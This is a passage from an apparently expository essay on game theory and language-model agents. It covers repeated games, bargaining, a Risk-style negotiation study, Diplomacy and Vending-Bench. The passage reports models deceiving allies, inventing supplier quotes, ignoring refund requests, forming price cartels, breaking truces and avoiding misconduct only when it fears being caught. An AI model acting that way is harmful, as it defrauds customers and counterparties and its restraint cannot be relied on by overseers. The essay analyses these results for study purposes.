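| 0.25 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | +4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | +16 |

A high enough w makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, however long they expect to keep meeting.

A partner that punishes less harshly needs a longer future to deter defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An agent can defect against it once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. The agent gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 if there is a next round, so it is better off cooperating only if w, the probability of a next round, is at least 2/3.

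### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) recounts that tit-for-tat did better than far more elaborate programs.

Tit-for-tat scored well overall because so many of its matches were draws in which both sides cooperated. It can at best draw a match, since it never defects more often than its partner does. A program that exploits its opponents can win every match and still finish with a lower total.

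The tournaments also didn't show that tit-for-tat is best in every population. A single tit-for-tat player among constant defectors would come last, because it cooperates in the first round of each match and gets nothing in return. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, conclude more modestly that there is no clear winner but some types of strategy generally do better.

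Singh and colleagues then entered language models in a similar tournament against 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, and that they tended to cooperate first, retaliate and forgive.

This is weak evidence, though. The main text doesn't name the models, and the comparison with people uses ten participants. According to the abstract, the models adapt to a changed opponent about as fast as people or faster, but according to the introduction, they adapt more slowly. The results also list a payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated in 81% of rounds. Under the stated rules, a player that cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4 per round, so the payoff column must measure something else or contain an error.

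### Cooperating with and without retaliation

An agent that always cooperates looks the same as a tit-for-tat player until somebody defects. Their results can then be very different. With a 0.9 chance of another round, the player on the left can expect these totals:

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
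| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat scores only 1 point less than the cautious policy, constant defection, against a constant defector, and 16 points more against another tit-for-tat agent. So in a population with only these two policies, tit-for-tat does better if more than 1 in 17 of the agents it meets also play tit-for-tat. If w is 0.75, the share must be more than 1 in 5.

Unconditional cooperators change this calculation because they reward defection. If more than about 44% of the others cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, a newcomer does better by always defecting. Mice likewise made Maynard Smith and Price's population of retaliators easier to exploit.

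Language models sometimes cooperate in this unconditional way, as they did in the shared-fund game that Huynh and colleagues ran.

### When the next meeting becomes unlikely

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases, in which every agent played every other agent. After each phase, the strategies that had scored well gained copies and the others lost them.

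The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, so w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The more advanced pair of models, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, had these results:

| Chance of ending each round | GPT-4o-mini's cooperation | GPT-4o-mini's copies at the end | Gemini's cooperation | Gemini's copies at the end |
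|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |

GPT-4o-mini's cooperativeness was therefore harmful only when w was below the threshold of 0.5. In the tournament below that threshold, it never defected first and disappeared after two phases. In the longest matches, it gained a copy while Gemini gained none.

Two models classified the written reasons for decisions in short matches. Where they agreed, Gemini's reasons mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 decisions, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o-mini. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning affects the move, though a few examples can't establish that.

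The tournament rules magnified small differences in score. A strategy's number of copies depended on the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 20% below average lost about 36% of its copies before rounding. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, so they can't tell how often GPT-4o-mini would have died out.

Tit-for-tat itself never held more than 3 of the 24 places, and it disappeared in the 75% tournament along with GPT-4o-mini. A "Bayesian" program that guessed its opponent's strategy and chose the best reply grew to seven copies in one of the longer tournaments. Copying an opponent's last move is a good rule for an agent that can't work out its opponent's strategy, but an agent that can work it out may do better.

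The last tournament suggests that forgiveness alone didn't cause GPT-4o-mini's trouble. It began with four copies each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a player that moved at random, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. After a partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Yet Claude finished with five copies, GPT-4o-mini with three and Gemini with six. Forgiving a partner may not do much harm when most partners tend to cooperate, although the two-copy gap between Claude and GPT-4o-mini in a single run could easily be luck.

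### Behaviour in the last round

Two players who know that round ten is the last have a reason to defect in it. If both will defect in round ten anyway, cooperating in round nine can't lead to cooperation in round ten, so they have a reason to defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to each earlier round. Players who follow it back to round one defect in every round and earn 10 each over ten rounds, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating.

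People don't usually follow it that far, and many language models don't either. Affonso told 25 models how many rounds they would play. Three of them show how much their behaviour differed:

| | Cooperation in round ten | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

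By comparison, people typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate of the 25 models, but it seldom cooperated with a partner that had just defected (last column), so its behavior was closer to tit-for-tat than to unconditional cooperation. Oddly, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22% of rounds) than after its partner had cooperated (14%).

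An agent loses little by cooperating in the last round of a match that has gone well. Against a partner that cooperates throughout, it scores 30 points instead of the 32 it would get by defecting in that round. If the partner defects only in round ten, the agent gets 27 and the partner 32, and both still do much better than constant defectors. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's best models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may just not apply the backward reasoning.

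The overall cooperation rates are harder to interpret because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models in the study played only against fixed strategies, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other models and itself. An agent's cooperation rate can depend heavily on its opponents even if its policy never changes. For example, over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player's cooperation rate is 100% against a constant cooperator and 10% against a constant defector. GPT-5 Nano's rate of 1.5% is easier to interpret, because it rarely cooperated even with a partner that had just cooperated.

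Two models appear in both Affonso's experiment and Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 50% of the time in the experiment and at least 87% in the tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in the experiment and 85% in the tournaments' longer matches. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

A company's next model also may not behave like its last. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Affonso reports 51,906 trials in total, but the two experimental designs as described would add up to about 57,900.

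### Asking models for a whole strategy

A model that picks one move at a time may react to details of the prompt. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked ChatGPT-4o to write complete strategies in advance, which it then turned into computer programs. For each style of prompt it wrote 25 aggressive strategies, 25 cooperative ones and 25 neutral ones. These played matches of 1,000 rounds, with the following average payoffs per round under the simplest prompt:

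| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

This is another stag hunt, in which each strategy, aggressive or cooperative, is the best reply to itself. When the two meet, the aggressive strategy outscores the cooperative one by 2.09 to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies earn 3.00 each.

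Asking the model to criticise and revise its strategies removed the conflict. Against aggressive strategies, the revised cooperative ones earned 2.53 and aggressive ones earned 2.20, so a player had no reason to choose aggression. The revised aggressive strategies also cooperated more and earned more than before. Willis and colleagues see a danger in this because it made those strategies more attractive to anyone who wanted to use them.

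#### How the starting mix decides the outcome

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, adds strategies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has the three attitudes compete for places in a population of twelve. At each step, one player is copied, with a probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. The run ends when all twelve share one attitude.

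When runs started with four players of each attitude, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive players took over in 14 of 100 runs, compared with about 33 expected by chance. When runs started with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes, the aggressive players took over in 66, compared with 67 expected by chance.

The payoffs in the table explain the difference. In the balanced population, an aggressive player averages 2.08 per round and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive players, both average 1.94, so selection initially favours neither. The averages change because players using the same strategies are likely to meet different opponents.

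Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), with three styles of prompt and 500 runs for each condition. The table below shows the lowest and highest shares of runs that ended with only aggressive players, across the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The last column covers runs in which each player had a 10% chance in every round of making the opposite move from the one it intended.

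| Starting population | Expected by luck | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression took over less often than chance would predict in every combination, even when it started with a majority. With errors and an aggressive majority, it took over in more than half the runs in every combination. But in nine of the twelve combinations, this was still less often than its starting share would predict, so errors mostly removed its disadvantage without giving it a clear advantage.

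The results differ a good deal between models, and it's not clear why. Some of the differences could come from programming, because each company's own model turned its strategies into code, whereas Willis and colleagues had used ChatGPT-4o for everything. The small populations may matter too. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which used a different selection process, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group as a whole.

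#### When a friendly move looks hostile

Errors are so harmful because a retaliating player responds to an accidental defection as it would to a deliberate one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies it, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Over a long match with occasional errors, each of the four possible outcomes happens a quarter of the time, and both players average 2.25. Two players that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 with a 10% error rate.

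In Willis and colleagues' experiment, errors reduced the payoff between cooperative strategies from 3.00 to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's strategies did worse than plain tit-for-tat would have. Their payoff was 2.51 when the prompt had first described a realistic situation, such as trade talks, instead of a game, possibly because a realistic story makes it easier for a model to recognize that a hostile move might be an accident.

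An agent can limit the damage by forgiving occasionally. Payne and Alloui-Cros's "generous" version of tit-for-tat, for example, ignores 10% of defections. But too much forgiveness makes an agent as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator, so the right amount depends on how common accidents are compared with real attacks.

### Who pays when competitors cooperate

In the examples so far, cooperation has benefited all the players and affected nobody else. But competitors in a market can cooperate at their customers' expense.

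Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same product in a simple Cournot market. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Customers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm maximises its own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
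| Both firms hold back | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The firms gain 4 between them by holding back, and the customers lose 14. A firm that expects the other to produce 3 could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. If a firm expects that cheating will make both firms return permanently to producing 4, restraint is worthwhile when w is at least (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53. The patience and retaliation that sustain cooperation between partners can therefore also sustain a cartel.

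In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game and a game in which they bid for shares of a network's capacity. The agents tended to cooperate, but they settled into the selfish equilibrium when told to maximise profit in the current round only.

In the capacity game, the prompt that led to cooperation also included instructions for achieving it. The agents were told that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would get the same capacity for less money, and were advised to match low bids and punish high ones. The result shows that the agents could carry out such a plan without talking to each other, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Yao and colleagues also found that the agents' concern for the joint payoff faded as the last round approached and was weak when they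 could see only the total of everyone's bids.

This cooperation, too, comes at someone else's expense, here the network owner's. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In equilibrium they bid 0.5 each, get half the capacity each and are left with a gain of 0.5 each. If they both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their gain rises to 0.9 each. The owner collects 0.2 instead of 1.0, so the bidders' combined extra gain of 0.8 comes entirely from the owner.

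The study calls the cooperative result the best for social welfare, but it counts only the players' payoffs. Its Cournot players are buyers, so when they limit their purchases, their sellers lose. Price agreements between agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, raise the same question about effects on outsiders. An agent can have good reason to seek an agreement with its rivals even when people outside the agreement have good reason to prevent it.

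### Restraint with a shared resource

In other cases, restraint by competitors protects something they all need. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced the GovSim simulation, examines whether a society of language-model agents can sustain such cooperation over a shared resource.

To see why cooperation is difficult, suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 fish. Each month, after the agents fish, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10, 50 remain, and the lake is full again the next month. They can continue this indefinitely.

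Now suppose one agent takes 20 in the first month and everyone then goes back to taking 10. The lake holds 80 fish in the second month, 60 in the third and 20 in the fourth, when the agents catch the last of them. All five lose the fishery because one agent took 10 extra fish. They could have saved it by taking only 6 each in the second month, but then the four agents that did nothing wrong would each have given up 4 fish to help make up for the fifth's greed.

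Tit-for-tat doesn't work well here because an agent that responds to overfishing by overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, including those who showed restraint. The group needs a punishment that affects only the offender, such as a fine or a ban from the lake.

The temptation to defect can also be greater than in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other four agents take 10 each, the fifth could take the remaining 60 and leave nothing. Taking 10 a month earns more only if the agent expects to fish for more than six months, so w must be above 5/6. If all the agents know which month is the last, none has a selfish reason to leave any fish that month.

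### What the matrix games leave out

In most of these experiments, each player chose between two moves whose meaning was obvious. Real actions are often ambiguous. A firm that cuts its price may be attacking a rival or clearing old stock, and a robot that blocks a corridor may be stuck. The experiments with errors cover accidental moves, but not disagreement over whether a move was hostile.

The players were also equally powerful, and tit-for-tat protects an agent only to the extent that the agent can hurt the other side. Suppose a weaker partner's retaliation reduces a strong agent's payoff to only 2.5 per round instead of 1. The strong agent then has a reason to cooperate only if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If the partner can't push that payoff below 3, no value of w below 1 gives the strong agent a reason to cooperate.

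Perhaps most importantly, no player could eliminate its opponent during a match. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments eliminated strategies between phases, but a player that had suffered a defection could always respond if the match continued. Suppose instead that a first defection has a probability e of destroying the partner before it can respond, and that the survivor then earns 3 per round. Cooperation is worthwhile only if w is at least 1/(2 − e). This threshold is 0.5 if elimination is impossible, about 0.67 if it has a 50% chance, and about 0.91 if it has a 90% chance. If a first defection always destroys the partner, the prospect of future rounds gives the agent no reason to cooperate.

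## Negotiating, and keeping or breaking the deal

In most of those repeated games, players could respond to each other only through their moves. Agents that can talk have more ways to be cautious, because they can ask for terms before acting and hold out for better ones. They can also lie about what they will do.

### Why patience earns better terms

An agent that would rather bargain than fight can still be in a strong position, because its share depends largely on how well it can tolerate delay. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in a 1982 model in which two players divide a prize. One player proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the second player makes the next proposal one round later, and they keep alternating until someone accepts. Each player values a payoff one round later at a fraction d of the same payoff now, so a patient player has a d close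 to 1.

The solution comes from working out what a refusal is worth:

1. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes.
2. Player 2 can refuse, wait a round and keep y, which is worth d2·y today. Player 1 offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − d2·y.
3. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x.
4. Substituting one into the other gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

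| First proposer's d | Other player's d | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% |

Patience matters much more here than proposing first. A player with a d of 0.9 who faces one with 0.8 gets 71% if it proposes first and 64% if it proposes second. When rounds are short, as they would be for programs that exchange offers in seconds, proposing first hardly matters. A player that loses 1% of the value per round gets about two-thirds against one that loses 2%, whoever proposes first.

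Nobody in the model waits, because the first offer is just good enough to accept. The patient player still benefits from being able to refuse, and an agent that accepts any first offer gives up this advantage without knowing it. Suppose two players are dividing $100, and the first proposer has a d of 0.9 and the responder 0.8. Refusing is worth $28.60 to the responder. If the offer is $20, the value of caution is V = 28.60 − 20 = +8.60, and if it is $35, V is −6.40.

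The model assumes that each player knows how patient the other is. If the proposer doesn't know how patient the responder is, an impatient responder will want to seem patient. Saying "I can wait" proves nothing, since both kinds of responder would say it. Turning down a decent offer is better evidence of patience, because delay hurts an impatient player more, but both sides then lose time.

Even if an AI agent isn't impatient by nature, a limited budget for computation or a rival that might take the deal first can lower its d, just as mounting bills would lower a human negotiator's.

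### When unenforced talk carries information

In Rubinstein's model an accepted offer is final, but agents often have to rely on promises that nobody enforces, which economists call cheap talk. O'Neill and colleagues, citing a 1996 article by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, note that such talk can change outcomes even among perfectly rational players. The listener learns something from it only if a speaker with different intentions would not have said the same thing.

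In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans to defect still wants the other player to cooperate, so it gains by promising to cooperate. A player who means to cooperate makes the same promise, so the other player can't use the promise to tell which of the two it is facing.

Talk works better in the stag hunt. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to claim that it will hunt stag. A player who intends to hunt stag has a strong reason to say so. A promise to hunt stag is therefore fairly believable, but this depends on the exact payoffs. If hares were easier to catch while the other player hunted stag, a hare hunter would also want the other to hunt stag, and would make the same promise. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990.

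In chicken, yielding is easier to communicate than toughness. A driver who plans to swerve still wants the other to swerve, since that gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so either kind of driver might say "I'm going straight." Saying "I'll swerve" encourages the other to go straight, so only a driver who really will swerve would want to say it. This is why Schelling's bargainers bind themselves instead of just announcing that they won't give in.

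A promise can also be credible when the speaker is likely enough to meet the listener again and need their trust. In a game that only one player can win, the speaker may not expect to need that trust for long.

### Private deals in a conquest game

*Cooperate to Compete* has agents play a simplified version of the board game *Risk*, in which four players fight over 12 territories. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation of up to eight messages. It may also send up to two troops to another player's territory, which gives it something concrete to offer. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can break agreements, and the only deterrent is how the other players react.

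The first player to hold two diagonally opposite regions of the four-region board wins. There are only two such pairs, so any rival wants either the same pair or the other one. Players want allies who are after the other pair, so everyone has a reason to claim to a potential ally that their goals don't clash, whatever their secret objective is.

In one game, the Yellow agent hid a conflicting objective from Blue and allied with both Blue and Green. It persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue betrayed Yellow in the middle of the game. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several turns, and then betrayed Blue to win on turn 17.

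Negotiating still helped on average. When the researchers barred one agent from all negotiation, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. An agent that refuses to make deals because promises are unreliable would probably do badly in this game.

#### People against language models

The researchers ran 1,136 games in all. In 82 of them, one of 40 people from their university played against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents in every seat, first with a random mixture of six models and then with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the human's place.

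| | People | Mixed AI agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People walked away from more negotiations and gave away almost nothing. (Their deal rate also appears as 83.5% in one place, still well below the models'.) According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents. The difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant, but the gap between people and the mixed agents could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

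Gemini accepted first offers most readily, promised the most troops and kept the most agreements, yet won about as often as people did. These results don't fit the idea that hard bargaining wins. Gemini may have picked better deals to accept, or been better at the fighting. The mixed group also included some weak models, so part of the gap between that group and people is due to skill.

### What the prompts changed

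The prompt experiments are better evidence because they keep the models the same. Each experiment added short strategic advice to one agent's prompt and used 162 starting positions.

| Added advice | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask others for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
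| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |

The rise to 32.7% therefore came from encouraging deception. GPT-5.2 judged from the agents' private notes that they deceived their partner in 83% of the negotiations they started.

But they didn't break many more agreements, keeping 62% of them compared with 71% before. They had been prompted to convince others that moves which helped the agent were also in the others' interest, which is different from making a pact and attacking anyway. So the result is some evidence that deception helps against these opponents, but little evidence that breaking deals does.

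Asking for troops worked nearly as well as deception and hardly changed the agents' honesty. Based on the percentages, the agents that asked for troops won about 50 of 162 games, compared with about 53 for the deceivers. The agents that asked received 0.56 promises of troops per deal, up from 0.29, but they also promised more in return. An agent may have been able to get much of what the deceivers gained just by making more ambitious requests.

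All of these gains are uncertain. The three successful prompts have p-values between 0.017 and 0.041, but the researchers made five comparisons with the same baseline, four for the prompts and one for the ban on negotiation. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of these is that low. The shared baseline is also slightly below the 25% or so of games that an average player should win in a fair four-player game. Measured against 25%, the improvements are 6 to 8 percentage points instead of 9 to 11.

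The results also depend on the other agents' policies. The opponents were language models without the new advice, and about 94% of negotiations between such agents ended in a deal. A demanding or dishonest agent may do much worse against people, or against copies of itself. Every game also started afresh, so no partner could remember an agent's lies from earlier games.

The one-partner prompt is the closest thing here to a test of loyalty. It made agents more honest and reliable, and they seemed to win less often, though the drop from 22.2% to 16.7% could be chance (p = 0.10). The prompt advised agents to return to the same partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which is unusually rigid loyalty and also kept them from forming other alliances. The lower win rate is therefore weak evidence about whether keeping promises hurts an agent's chances of winning.

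### Peace-seekers and o3 at Diplomacy

Negotiation plays an even larger part in the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven powers compete for control of Europe, talking privately before each turn and then revealing their moves simultaneously. In 2025, the media company Every had language models play the game against each other. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful and relied heavily on deceiving its rivals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tended to look for peaceful outcomes.

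In one game, Opus started out allied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came close to winning. o3 persuaded Opus to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which was impossible because the game had to have a single winner. After the new coalition stopped Gemini, o3 turned on Opus and won.

Opus's mistake was to believe an offer that it could have checked against the rules. An honest player could have checked it too, so this story doesn't show that honest players lose. Staying loyal wouldn't have won Opus the game, since its ally was about to win. A better policy might have been to help contain Gemini while guarding its own border against o3.

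Better planning may also have helped o3 win. O'Neill and colleagues chose a simpler game partly because *Diplomacy* is so complex that planning ability affects results more than how agents coordinate does.

### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has collected the most detailed record of how models treat agreements when money is at stake. In its single-player test, Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and runs the business for a simulated year. The prompt includes an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models with the same goal run machines at the same location, and can email, trade with and pay each other.

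A model in the Arena negotiates with both suppliers and rivals. Deals with rivals are mostly agreements to keep prices up, so a model that seeks agreement with them is usually trying to fix prices at customers' expense. A model that refuses to join and undercuts everyone is being competitive and decisive, and is behaving better than the models that join.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did roughly this. It refunded every customer and cited real prices to suppliers, and it made more money in the Arena than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which invented competing quotes when it haggled with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says GPT-5.5 won simply by offering lower prices, and quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, calling it "basically clean", though Andon Labs did see it take part in some price cartels. Opus 4.7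 did better in the single-player test, so GPT-5.5's win doesn't seem to come from being better at running a vending machine in general.

#### Opus 4.8: better behaved and poorer

Anthropic's next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.8, is the strongest evidence for the view that good behaviour reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer lied about refunds or used its supplies to control a competitor's prices, as earlier Claude models had. But it earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models in the single-player test, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

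The details point to causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept charging well above its competitors for a Coke after sales had stopped. Anthropic's explanation in the Opus 4.8 system card includes poor robustness against adversarial agents, which fits the money lost to scams.

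Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

It also still fixed prices. In one case it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened a price war against agents that didn't keep to an agreed price. When it did turn down a bad idea, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of being caught, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. That makes its restraint fragile, because a model that avoids cheating to escape punishment has less reason to avoid it where cheating goes unpunished.

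#### Fable 5: the cartel organiser that came last

Claude Fable 5 was less scrupulous than Opus 4.8. It went back to some of the older habits, such as telling a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist. In one run it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which suggests that Opus 4.8 didn't lose money because it was too scrupulous.

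Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel in those five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but this explains only part of the difference in cartels, since a larger share of Fable 5's emails were attempts to coordinate.

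The model is hard to classify because its reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered it again as "market stabilization". It was often aware that no real customer would suffer, so it could behave differently in a real shop.

### Opus 5 and the eleven broken truces

The Arena round of July 2026 had the most broken agreements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) played six games. The agents knew they were dealing with other AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so a model couldn't build a reputation from one game to the next. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. The agents could report each other to a "management" address, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that the address only ever sent an automatic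 reply.

According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed the first cartel. It suggested that nobody sell a bottled drink, which cost them $1.50, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. The next day, Opus matched the new price. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

A cent was enough because Arena customers, according to Andon Labs, almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose, for illustration, that the three machines share 90 customers a day and everyone buys from the cheapest machine.

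| Prices | Sol's profit per day |
|---|---|
| All three at $2.15 | $19.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, the others at $2.15 | $57.60 |
| All three at $2.14 | $19.20 |
| All three at $1.55 | $1.50 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the first day by breaking the deal. If the others then only match its price, it loses 30 cents a day compared with keeping the deal, and takes 127 days to lose its gain. If they retaliate with a price war at $1.55, it loses $18 a day and the gain is gone by the third day.

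The value of keeping this deal depends almost entirely on how the others respond, and Opus's response was mild. The deal is also a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise wasn't binding. A seller that plans to undercut the others has even more reason than an honest cartel member to want them to keep their prices up, so Sol's proposal shouldn't have reassured anyone.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It tried dividing products between the machines. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned some of its breaches while still negotiating, intending to undercut the others on the most profitable items.

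#### Two results that the press mixed up

Several news reports suggest that this conduct made Opus 5 the winner. Vending Times reports that it had the highest average balance of the three competing models, at $11,182. TechRepublic also presents that figure as a result of competition, but later says that Sol "still won".

The $11,182 comes from the single-player test, which has no rival machines and so no truces to break. The leaderboard for that test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87 over five runs, plus or minus $2,094, and GPT-5.6 Sol at $9,619.

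The Arena was much closer, and Sol seems to have finished ahead. The final balances were about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by RuntimeWire. Six games are too few to establish that Sol is better when the gap is only $400, but they don't show that Opus 5 won the contest by breaking 11 truces.

### Did breaking deals pay?

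The raw Arena balances are hard to interpret because the models differ in business skill. One rough correction is to divide what a model earned among rivals by what it earned alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a newer round, published in September, in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time.

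| Model | Balance alone | Balance in Arena | Arena ÷ alone | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% | Cartels, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% | Cartels, broke 2 truces |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% | No collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% | No collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% | No collusion |

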